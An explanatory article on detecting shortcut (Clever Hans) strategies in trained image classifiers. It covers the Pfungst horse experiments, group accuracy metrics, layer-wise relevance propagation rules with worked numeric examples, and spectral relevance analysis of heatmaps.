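# Detecting Shortcut Strategies in Trained Models with Explanations and Spectral Relevance Analysis

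## What a shortcut strategy is, and why test accuracy can miss it

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data through a cue that is not part of the intended problem. A model that uses one can score well on test data that contains the cue, then fail in ordinary use, where the cue may be missing. Researchers look for shortcuts with attribution methods, which score how much each feature of an input (each pixel, for an image) contributed to a prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used such scores to show that one image classifier recognised many horse photographs by a source tag, the copyright text printed in the corner. The paper also introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the scores for a whole dataset so that a person can judge a few strategies instead of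 thousands of images. Researchers now use the term Clever Hans predictor, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, for a model that gets right answers through a shortcut.

### The horse and the questioner

Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could add, spell, read the calendar and name musical tones. In 1904 a commission examined the horse at length. According to the course provider FutureLearn, its members included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer, several schoolteachers and a circus manager, and they concluded that there was no trickery. They then handed the investigation to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

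The person questioning Hans usually knew the answer, so Pfungst tested what happened when the questioner did not. He held up numeral cards so that nobody present could see the number, asked the horse to tap it, and compared the results with tests in which the questioner knew the number. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse was correct in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. For a card showing 8, Hans tapped 14 when von Osten had not seen the card, but 8 when von Osten knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when Pfungst repeated them with the answer known.

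These tests showed that the right answers depended on someone knowing them, but not how Hans got the information. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered two of 35 questions correctly (6%) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst had meanwhile found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the correct number, the questioner unintentionally jerked their head up slightly, and Hans stopped.

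In an earlier, less careful version of the blinder test, the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans answered 72% of those trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which raised the supposedly blindfolded horse's score to a little over half. Several observers concluded that Hans didn't need a visual signal, and a Berlin newspaper printed that conclusion.

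### Confounders and groups

The same structure appears in datasets used to train classifiers. Each example has a label, the answer the model should give. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. The cue is called a confounder. For Hans, the label was the right number of taps and the confounder was the questioner's head movement. Whether a cue is a confounder depends on what the model is for. The landscape behind an animal is a confounder when the task is to name the animal, but it is a good cue for naming the habitat.

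In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) give every example a class label *t* and a confounder label *q*, which is 1 if the confounder is present and 0 if it is absent. Where neither value is naturally "present", as with two background colours, they assign 0 and 1 arbitrarily. A group is the set of examples that share both labels, so two classes and one confounder make four groups.

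Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, in which nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. Suppose too that the model has learned to respond only to the background.

| Group | Share of the data | Model's output | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 49% | cow | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 1% | camel | 0% |
| Camel on grass | 1% | cow | 0% |
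| Camel on sand | 49% | camel | 100% |

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the collection before training and measure accuracy on it. This part has roughly the same proportions as the whole, so the model's accuracy on it is 0.49 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.49 × 100% = 98%. On a balanced test set, with a quarter of the images in each group, the same model scores 50%, the same as random guessing. On cows that stand on sand, it scores 0%.

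Average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy both reveal the failure. Ordinary accuracy is the weighted sum Σ π_g a_g, where π_g is group *g*'s share of the test set and a_g is the model's accuracy on that group. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the a_g, here (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest a_g, here 0%.

Ordinary accuracy can miss the shortcut because the two small groups together carry only 2% of the total weight. A model could go from getting every example in them wrong to getting every one right, and its ordinary accuracy would rise by only two points. Suppose a second model ignores the background and identifies the animal correctly 95% of the time in every group. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%, three points below that of the background model, so a developer who chooses between the two by test score will choose the background model. On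 the balanced set, the second model scores 95% and the background model scores 50%.

Training may not remove the shortcut either. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error over the training examples, and 98% of those examples agree with the shortcut. The remaining 2% often do not correct the rule because, as Delzer and Bender point out, a large network can easily overfit a few exceptions, in effect memorising those photographs, while keeping the shortcut for everything else. Accuracy on the training data can then reach 100% with the shortcut intact. Developers typically hold out another part of the data, the validation set, to compare versions of a model and tune its settings, but this too usually comes from the same collection and contains the same correlation.

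### Simplicity bias

So a shortcut can pass the usual test, but that does not yet explain why a network would learn it. In the example, the animal predicts the label every time and the background only 98% of the time, so a training procedure that only minimized error should eventually rely on the animal.

The common explanation for shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the easier of two predictive cues. Delzer and Bender describe networks that rely on background textures, colour casts and watermarks rather than on more complex features closer to the meaning of the image. Such cues are plausibly easier to learn because a small patch of an image is enough to detect grass, whereas detecting the outline of a cow requires relating distant parts of the picture.

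Much of the evidence concerns texture and shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) studied convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It drew on the finding that networks limited to small local patches could still recognise ImageNet objects without putting their parts together, so texture alone could in principle suffice. To find out which cue ordinary networks use, experimenters made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's shape filled in with an elephant's skin. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that people classified these images almost exclusively by shape, while ImageNet-trained networks showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their architecture. Tests on ordinary photographs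 would not have revealed this difference, because an object's shape and texture normally match in them.

Texture is not quite a confounder in the way grass is, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. The experiments show that networks come to depend on a local cue when it is enough for the training task, as one would expect from simplicity bias. They do not show that the resulting strategy is invalid, because its validity depends on whether the texture will be present when the model is used.

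Newer work suggests that the dependence persists in networks more recent than those of 2018. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and their colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 deep networks of many designs and training methods in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others showed many small copies of objects packed together, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall contour. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than the human participants wherever the silhouette was the only useful information. This is only indirect evidence about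 shortcuts. It shows how much a network's performance can drop when local cues are removed, but a network that fails on silhouettes may not be using a shortcut on the photographs its developers built it for.

The measured gap between humans and networks also depends on what experimenters count as shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a study from May 2026, used 120,000 computer-generated images of objects with the wrong texture. Humans were much better than any of the networks at classifying the objects by shape, but the difference was larger when only the outer contour defined the shape and smaller when shading and attached shadows gave cues to depth. A black silhouette is therefore close to the hardest case for a network, and probably underestimates how much these models use shape in a normal picture.

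Video provides a more direct example of one cue displacing another. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) studies models meant to recognise people by how they move, using clips of basketball free throws. A single frame can also identify a player by face and jersey. Some models were trained on the full picture and others on silhouettes, which remove face, jersey and texture. The full-picture models were more vulnerable to changes in appearance. When each model's internal features were used to find the five clips closest to a given clip, the silhouette models returned players who looked more varied, which fits the view that these models had learned something about how the body moves through the shot. This suggests that the motion cue was learnable all along, and that the networks relied on it once the easier cue was removed.

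### What group accuracies require

Worst-group accuracy plainly exposes the cow-and-camel model's shortcut, but dividing the test set into groups requires a confounder label for every image. Delzer and Bender note that many methods for correcting shortcuts assume such labels, which are rarely available in practice. Adding them takes extra work, and annotators can label only a cue that they already suspect.

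Worst-group accuracy can hide a shortcut if the developer groups the test images by the wrong feature. Suppose the developer of the cow-and-camel model worries about lighting and sorts the images into cows by day, cows at dusk, camels by day and camels at dusk. If lighting is unrelated to background, 98% of the cows in each light stand on grass and 98% of the camels stand on sand. The model, which classifies by background, then scores 98% in all four groups. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore also 98%, and the model appears to have no weakness.

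Checking every cue anyone can think of soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no cues and two classes make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, most of them empty or nearly empty in a test set of ordinary size. Even when the right cue is known, accuracy on the rare groups is calculated from very few images. A test set of 1,000 photographs with the proportions above has ten cows on sand, so one image changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples makes performance on the small groups an unreliable basis for choosing between models or tuning them.

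Testing a model on photographs from a different source is a sensible precaution, and the developer does not need to suspect a particular shortcut to do it. If accuracy falls, something was wrong, but the developer still does not know what. If accuracy holds, the model may still be using a shortcut, because the new photographs may contain the same correlation as the old ones. People everywhere photograph cows in meadows, for example.

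All of these measures depend only on whether outputs are right. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue, about tools for interpreting language models, that a behavioural test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike throughout the test. The same applies to two image classifiers with the same score. Lapuschkin and colleagues argued on similar grounds that test-set error is not enough to judge whether a model's strategy is valid, and that one must also examine what individual decisions depend on.

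Pfungst guessed that the questioner's knowledge mattered, so he could design his first experiment to remove it. Nobody had guessed that the copyright text on the horse photographs mattered. Attribution doesn't require such a guess, because it scores every pixel, whether or not anyone has thought of the cue that the pixel belongs to. A developer who finds high scores on the grass instead of on the cow has a candidate confounder to label and test. How far to trust that finding depends on how the method computes its scores.

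## How layer-wise relevance propagation attributes a prediction to input features

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a model's output score back through the layers until every input feature has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the source tag on the horse photographs. The shares add up to the score, but a score can be divided in many ways, and two reasonable ways can differ on whether a feature counted for or against the output.

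### Why each prediction needs its own explanation

A linear model computes a score f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where x_i is the value of feature *i*, w_i is its weight and b is a constant bias. Feature *i* contributes w_i x_i to the score, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* points out. The weights are the same for every example, so one list of weights describes the whole model.

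Nonlinear models have no such list. A network with two inputs is enough to show why. It has two hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- output = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and the output is 8. When both inputs are positive and x₁ is larger, the network computes (x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂, so raising x₂ lowers the output. If x₂ is larger instead, h₂ is zero and the network computes x₁ + x₂. Raising x₂ then raises the output, so no single weight for x₂ is right in both cases.

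Averaging explanations over many examples can hide the different features a model uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average over all the ship images shows only that the middle of the picture matters.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

An explanation of a model's output can show which small changes to the input would alter that output, or how much each input feature contributed to it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less like a car, while a decomposition shows what makes it a car.

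Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. At (3, 1) the gradient of the small network is (3, −1). A common version squares these rates, giving scores of 9 and 1. If both inputs double to (6, 2), the output doubles to 16, but the gradient and the scores stay the same. The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, here 10, and have no fixed relation to the output.

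Gradients of deep networks are also unstable. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed successive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, an image classifier. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so two nearly identical frames can have quite different sensitivity maps. Gradients are also hard to use for finding a shortcut such as a source tag, because removing the tag is a large change to the image and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

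A decomposition assigns each feature a relevance R_i so that the relevances sum to the output, Σ R_i = f(x). Positive relevance indicates evidence for the class, and negative relevance indicates evidence against it. The sum alone is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that one could meet it by giving every pixel an equal share or the first pixel the whole score. LRP narrows the choice by requiring conservation at every neuron, and its usual rules divide the relevance according to what each neuron contributed when the network made its prediction.

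### The backward pass

Let neuron *i* in one layer have activation a_i, and let w_ij be the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer. Neuron *i* then contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to neuron *j*. LRP runs the network once to compute all these contributions, then works backwards through the layers.

1. The relevance of the output neuron is the output score f(x). In a classifier with several classes, the user picks the neuron for the class of interest and takes its score before softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
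2. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it. The share that goes to neuron *i* is the message R_i←j. Under the basic rule, R_i←j = (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j, so the messages from *j* add up to R_j.
3. Neuron *i* may feed several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer until they reach the input.

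Both steps preserve the total relevance, so the relevances in every layer sum to f(x). A neuron is relevant if it contributed to other relevant neurons.

In the small network, the output of 8 consists of 4 from h₁ and 2 × 2 = 4 from h₂, so each hidden neuron has relevance 4. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 3 and 1 to h₁, so h₁ passes relevance of 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. They contributed 3 and −1 to h₂, which total 2, so h₂ passes 4 × 3/2 = 6 to x₁ and 4 × (−1/2) = −2 to x₂. The final relevances are 3 + 6 = 9 for x₁ and 1 − 2 = −1 for x₂, which sum to the output of 8.

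Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same numbers, 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × (−1) = −1. The two calculations always agree in a ReLU network without biases. Bach and colleagues show that when there are biases, a neuron under the basic rule passes on only the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of its relevance, where z_j is its total input including the bias b_j. They suggest spreading the rest over the inputs if necessary.

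This loss can leave an input with no relevance even when the output depends on it. For example, a model that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0 when x is 0 and 1 whenever x is at least 1. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0 and the entire output comes from the bias, so the basic rule gives x no relevance, even though setting x to 0 would change the output to 0. A shortcut that works in this way could be missing from the heatmap, which shows each pixel's relevance as a colour.

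For a colour image, researchers usually add the relevances of a pixel's red, green and blue values to get one relevance per pixel. They can also add the relevances of all the pixels in a region, for example to calculate what proportion of a "horse" score is attributed to the corner that holds the source tag.

LRP also works on models other than neural networks if their computation has layers. The classifier that relied on the source tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools descriptions of small image regions into one long vector and feeds this to a linear classifier. LRP first divides the score among the entries of the vector, then among the regional descriptions, and finally spreads each description's share evenly over the pixels it covers. The heatmaps are therefore coarse. When Bach and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a classifier that distinguished polygons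 from circles, pixels just outside a shape took on the colour of the shape, because some of the descriptions covered squares 36 pixels wide.

### The choice of rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, including the basic rule. The basic rule's practical weakness is that messages become huge when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, a neuron with relevance 5 and contributions of 100 and −99 sends messages of 500 and −495.

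The table lists the alternatives that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. A superscript plus or minus means that only the positive or only the negative contributions count.

| Rule | Fraction of R_j that goes to neuron *i* | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (ε) | z_ij / (Σ z_ij ± ε) | Layers near the output; top layer of the Fisher vector classifier |
| Alpha-beta (αβ) | α z_ij⁺ / Σ z_ij⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ z_ij⁻, with α − β = 1 | Convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image |
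| w-squared (w²) | w_ij² / Σ w_ij² | Input layer |
| Flat | 1 / (number of inputs to *j*) | Input layer; regional descriptions in the Fisher vector classifier |

The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant of the same sign. In the example of the nearly cancelling contributions, ε = 1 halves the messages to 250 and −247.5. However, they now sum to 2.5 instead of 5, because the constant absorbs the rest.

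The alpha-beta rule treats excitation and inhibition separately, which avoids the cancellation. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes the positive-part rule, which divides relevance among only the excitatory contributions. In the small network, h₁ still sends 3 units to x₁ and 1 to x₂, but x₁ now receives all 4 of h₂'s units because it is the only input that excites h₂, so the relevances are 7 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

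Both results sum to 8, but the relevance of the second feature changes from −1 to 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 8 to 9, so the net effect of x₂ is to lower the output. The positive-part rule counts how x₂ increases h₁ but leaves out how it decreases h₂. A positive relevance here therefore does not mean that the output would have been lower without the feature. When the output is positive, this rule never produces a negative relevance, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class.

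Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend α = 2 and β = 1 when the user needs negative relevance or when the heatmaps are too diffuse. Applied at h₂, the only neuron in the small network with an inhibitory input, this setting gives x₁ a relevance of 11 and x₂ a relevance of −3. The later gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, which moves it gradually from the basic rule towards the positive-part rule as γ increases. At γ = 1 it gives 7.8 and 0.2. The relevance of x₂ changes from negative to positive at γ = 2/3, so its sign depends on the user's choice of γ.

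The w-squared and flat rules ignore input values, which is useful in the first layer. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-part rule to explain networks that play Atari video games, but switched to the w-squared rule for the lowest layer. The positive-part rule would have given black background pixels no relevance there, however much the network depended on them, because their value is zero. In the small network, the w-squared and flat rules both assign relevances of 4 and 4 to the inputs.

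The flat rule can also assign relevance to a feature that the network does not use. If the small network had a third input connected to both hidden neurons with a weight of zero, the flat rule would give it a third of the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists as a general property of LRP that, under certain rules, a feature with no effect on the output can have nonzero relevance.

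In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. Applying the basic rule throughout a network usually produces a noisy heatmap, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023). *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and, near the input, a rule designed for pixels. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, describes using the basic rule in fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, the alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers and the flat rule at the bottom. The relevance scores depend heavily on these choices, so a report that says only that a heatmap "comes from LRP" omits much of the method.

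### Deep Taylor decomposition

The 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues gave several of these rules a common theoretical framework, deep Taylor decomposition. It starts from the idea of explaining an output by comparing the input with a reference input for which the output is zero. For a building detector, the reference might be the same photograph with the building blurred. A first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) around the reference x̃ gives feature *i* a relevance equal to the gradient at x̃ times the difference x_i − x̃_i.

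Searching for a good reference point for a whole deep network is slow, and it can end at an image that a person can't tell from the original even though the network's output has dropped to zero. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron, where reference points are easy to find. Different choices of reference point lead to different LRP rules.

For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has relevance 2h₂, so the gradient of its relevance is (2, −2). The neuron outputs zero wherever x₁ = x₂.

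| Reference | Difference from (3, 1) | Messages to x₁ and x₂ | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 6 and −2 | Basic |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 and 0 | Positive-part |
| (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 and 2 | w-squared |

The basic rule compares the input with one in which both features are absent. The positive-part rule compares it with one in which only the feature that excites the neuron is lowered, until the neuron switches off. The w-squared rule uses the nearest reference, in which x₁ is lower and x₂ is higher. Compared with that reference, the low value of x₂ helped keep h₂ active, so x₂ gets a positive message. Each row is correct for the reference its rule uses, so the different signs for x₂ don't indicate a calculation error.

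The nearest reference may not be a valid image. For h₁ it is (1, −1), but a pixel whose brightness starts at zero cannot be −1. Montavon and colleagues therefore derived the bounded-pixel rule, which keeps the reference within the permitted range. They compared it with other methods on a network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis put considerable weight on the empty border of the image, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. The w-squared and bounded-pixel rules conserved all of it, as the theory guarantees for this kind of network, and the bounded-pixel heatmaps lined up better with the digits.

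That network had a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, the derivation assumes that biases are zero or negative and that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, which is only approximately true. The framework therefore gives a reason for choosing certain rules, but separate tests are needed to determine whether the resulting heatmap is faithful to a particular deep network.

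### Other attribution methods

Four other methods are common in the literature on shortcuts, and Samek and colleagues give a formula for each.

**Occlusion** covers one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output falls: R_i = f(x) − f(x with part *i* covered). It is the most direct of the four methods, but a grey patch may itself be unlike the data the model was trained on, so some researchers fill the gap with generated content.

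**LIME** samples altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model with weights v_i to the outputs, giving the most influence to copies closest to the input. The relevance of feature *i* is its weight times its value, v_i x_i. These relevance scores depend on how far the samples lie from the original input.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. A feature's relevance is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. An exact calculation for *d* features requires evaluating 2^d combinations, so practical versions such as SHAP sample some of them.

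Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x̃ to the actual input x: R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt. Averaging makes the result less dependent on the erratic gradient at any one point.

Here is what each method gives for the small network, with zero standing for an absent feature.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 9 | −1 | 8 |
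| LRP, positive-part rule | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| LIME, all samples with x₁ > x₂ > 0 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Shapley values give x₂ zero because it raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Occlusion measures only the second case, and its scores do not sum to the output. x₁ is the most important feature in all six rows. A person looking for a shortcut can probably rely more on such agreement than on the sign of a small score.

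The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. Occlusion requires only the model's outputs, so it works even on a commercial model behind a web interface. Integrated gradients require access to the gradient, and LRP requires access to every layer and a suitable rule for each. But LRP is much faster. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, LRP produced 204.1 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 images would take 49 seconds with LRP, 29 minutes with integrated gradients and about 70 minutes with occlusion. The gap depends on settings such as the size of the covered patches, but it is large enough to matter when explaining a whole dataset.

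LRP is still being used and developed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies it to the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for calculating gradients, aiming to make it work on any model. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need additional rules. In 2026, Delzer and Bender named LRP, integrated gradients and concept relevance propagation (CRP) as important attribution methods. CRP is a variant of LRP that lets relevance flow only through chosen channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. If one channel responds to watermarks and another to mouths, the user can get a separate heatmap for each.

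## How spectral relevance analysis groups the explanations of a whole dataset

A heatmap explains only one of the thousands of decisions a trained model makes. PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark that includes the horse photographs with source tags, has 9,963 images in 20 object classes. LRP can compute heatmaps for that many images in under a minute, but a person who looked at each heatmap for five seconds would need almost 14 hours, and would have to remember them well enough to notice that a few dozen looked alike.

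Checking a sample of heatmaps saves time but can miss the shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that many images do not contain the confounder, so their heatmaps may look valid even if the model has learned to use it. If a model uses a shortcut on 1% of a class's images, a random sample of 50 heatmaps has about a 60% chance of including none from those images. Global methods, which describe a model as a whole, can measure only the effects of features that the investigator already had in mind, according to *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where several of the method's developers work.

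Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares every heatmap in a class with every other and sorts them into clusters. A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster.

### From heatmaps to a graph

The analyst first computes a heatmap for the class's score on every image in that class. Some classifiers, including the Fisher vector classifier, accept images of any shape, so the heatmaps may need to be brought to the same dimensions before a program can compare them. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell, which reduces the heatmap to 400 numbers and preserves its total relevance. Shrinking the heatmaps speeds up the later steps and makes the clusters more robust, probably because shifts of a few pixels no longer matter. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave qualitatively similar results.

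Each heatmap then becomes a node in a graph. The program finds its *k* nearest neighbours, meaning the *k* heatmaps whose numbers differ least from its own, and draws an edge to each. A matrix W records the edges, with w_ij equal to 1 if either of heatmaps *i* and *j* is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to log *n*, where *n* is the number of heatmaps, so *k* is about 6 for a class with 400 images.

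The minimum number of neighbours per heatmap limits how small a separate cluster can be. If every heatmap must have at least six neighbours, the heatmaps for a shortcut that the model uses on only five images cannot form a separate cluster, because each must also connect to heatmaps outside those five.

The edges can also have different weights. Delzer and Bender describe weights of exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two neighbouring heatmaps and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Neighbours at a distance of σ get a weight of 0.61, and neighbours at 3σ get 0.01. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried replacing the 1s in W with values based on distance and got very similar results.

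### What the eigenvalues show

The next step turns the graph into a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − W. D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the heatmaps' degrees. A heatmap's degree is the total weight of its edges.

Suppose, for example, that three of six heatmaps highlight an animal and the other three highlight a tag in the corner. Since log 6 is about 1.8, *k* is 2. Each heatmap's two nearest neighbours are the other two that highlight the same thing, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. Each row of L has a 2 on the diagonal, a −1 for each of the two neighbours and zeros elsewhere.

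An eigenvector of L is a list of six numbers, one for each heatmap, that multiplying by L only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which marks the animal heatmaps, has eigenvalue 0 because multiplying it by L gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for each animal heatmap and 0 for each tag heatmap. The list (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue 0. The other four eigenvalues are all 3. In any such graph, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

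Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. One of the animal heatmaps might also have a little relevance in the corner, and a weak edge would then connect it to one of the tag heatmaps.

| Weight of the joining edge | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| No edge | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3, 3.136 |
| 1 | 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3, 4.562 |

With a joining edge there is only one zero, because the graph is now in one piece, but the second eigenvalue stays small as long as the edge is weak. The reason is that the eigenvalue of an eigenvector f equals

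λ = Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)² / Σ f_i²,

where the upper sum runs over the edges. An edge adds to λ only if the two heatmaps it joins have different numbers, and a strong edge adds more than a weak one. Giving every heatmap the same number always yields zero. The second eigenvalue is the lowest value that any other list can reach if its numbers add up to zero.

If every animal heatmap gets 1 and every tag heatmap gets −1, only the joining edge has different numbers at its ends, so the formula gives 0.1 × 2² / 6 = 0.067. The true minimum, 0.064, is slightly lower because the eigenvector moves the two joined heatmaps a little towards each other, to 0.94 and −0.94. Any list that also separates heatmaps within a triangle has different numbers across edges of weight 1, so the next eigenvalue is as high as 3. A small eigenvalue therefore means that one can divide the heatmaps while cutting very little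 similarity, as expected if the model used two nearly separate strategies.

The jump from 0.064 to 3 is the eigengap. Two eigenvalues come before it, which suggests two clusters.

A small second eigenvalue without a jump after it is weaker evidence of separate groups. If an object sits slightly further to the right in each of 20 photographs, the heatmaps might form a chain, each similar only to the ones just before and after it. The first five eigenvalues of such a chain are 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.38. The second is smaller than in the example with two triangles, but the values rise steadily and there is no natural place to divide the chain.

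The eigengap can also disappear when there are several groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this with simulated data from four bell curves whose centres were 2 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they were no longer all zero, but a clear gap still followed the fourth. At 0.8 the curves overlapped so much that no clear gap remained. A class with no eigengap may therefore still contain several strategies whose heatmaps form overlapping clusters.

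### Assigning and drawing the clusters

The eigenvectors also show which heatmap belongs to which cluster. The program makes the first few eigenvectors the columns of a table called the spectral embedding. Each row is a short description of one heatmap. With two eigenvectors and a joining edge of 0.1, the animal heatmaps in the example have the rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.94), and the tag heatmaps have (1, −0.94), (1, −1) and (1, −1). A clustering method such as *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, can easily separate the two groups.

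Delzer and Bender note that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explain why they chose spectral clustering, and suggest that one reason may be that it can find irregularly shaped clusters. One could instead apply *k*-means directly to the 400 numbers of each heatmap, but it works best on compact, rounded clusters, so it would tend to cut a long chain of gradually changing heatmaps into pieces. Spectral clustering can keep the chain together because an edge connects each heatmap to the next.

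Lapuschkin and colleagues then plotted the result with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. This step is optional and does not affect the clusters. They computed the map from the edges of the graph. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses the spectral embedding instead, so that the groups visible on the map closely match the assigned clusters.

Another way to view a cluster is to average its heatmaps, as *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does for brain scans. Averaging hides fewer differences within a cluster than over a whole class, because the heatmaps in a cluster are similar.

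### Why SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of images

Spectral clustering can also be applied to the photographs themselves, but the clusters then reflect the composition and colours of the scene. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. About a fifth of the photographs had a source tag, but a tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are. In a heatmap, the tag dominates if the model relies on it, and the tagged photographs formed separate clusters when Lapuschkin and colleagues used the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps.

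A neural network's heatmaps for the same photographs did not separate in this way. The clusters therefore contain information about the model that the photographs alone could not provide. If the model ignores a confounder, that confounder should not produce its own cluster, even if it is common in the data.

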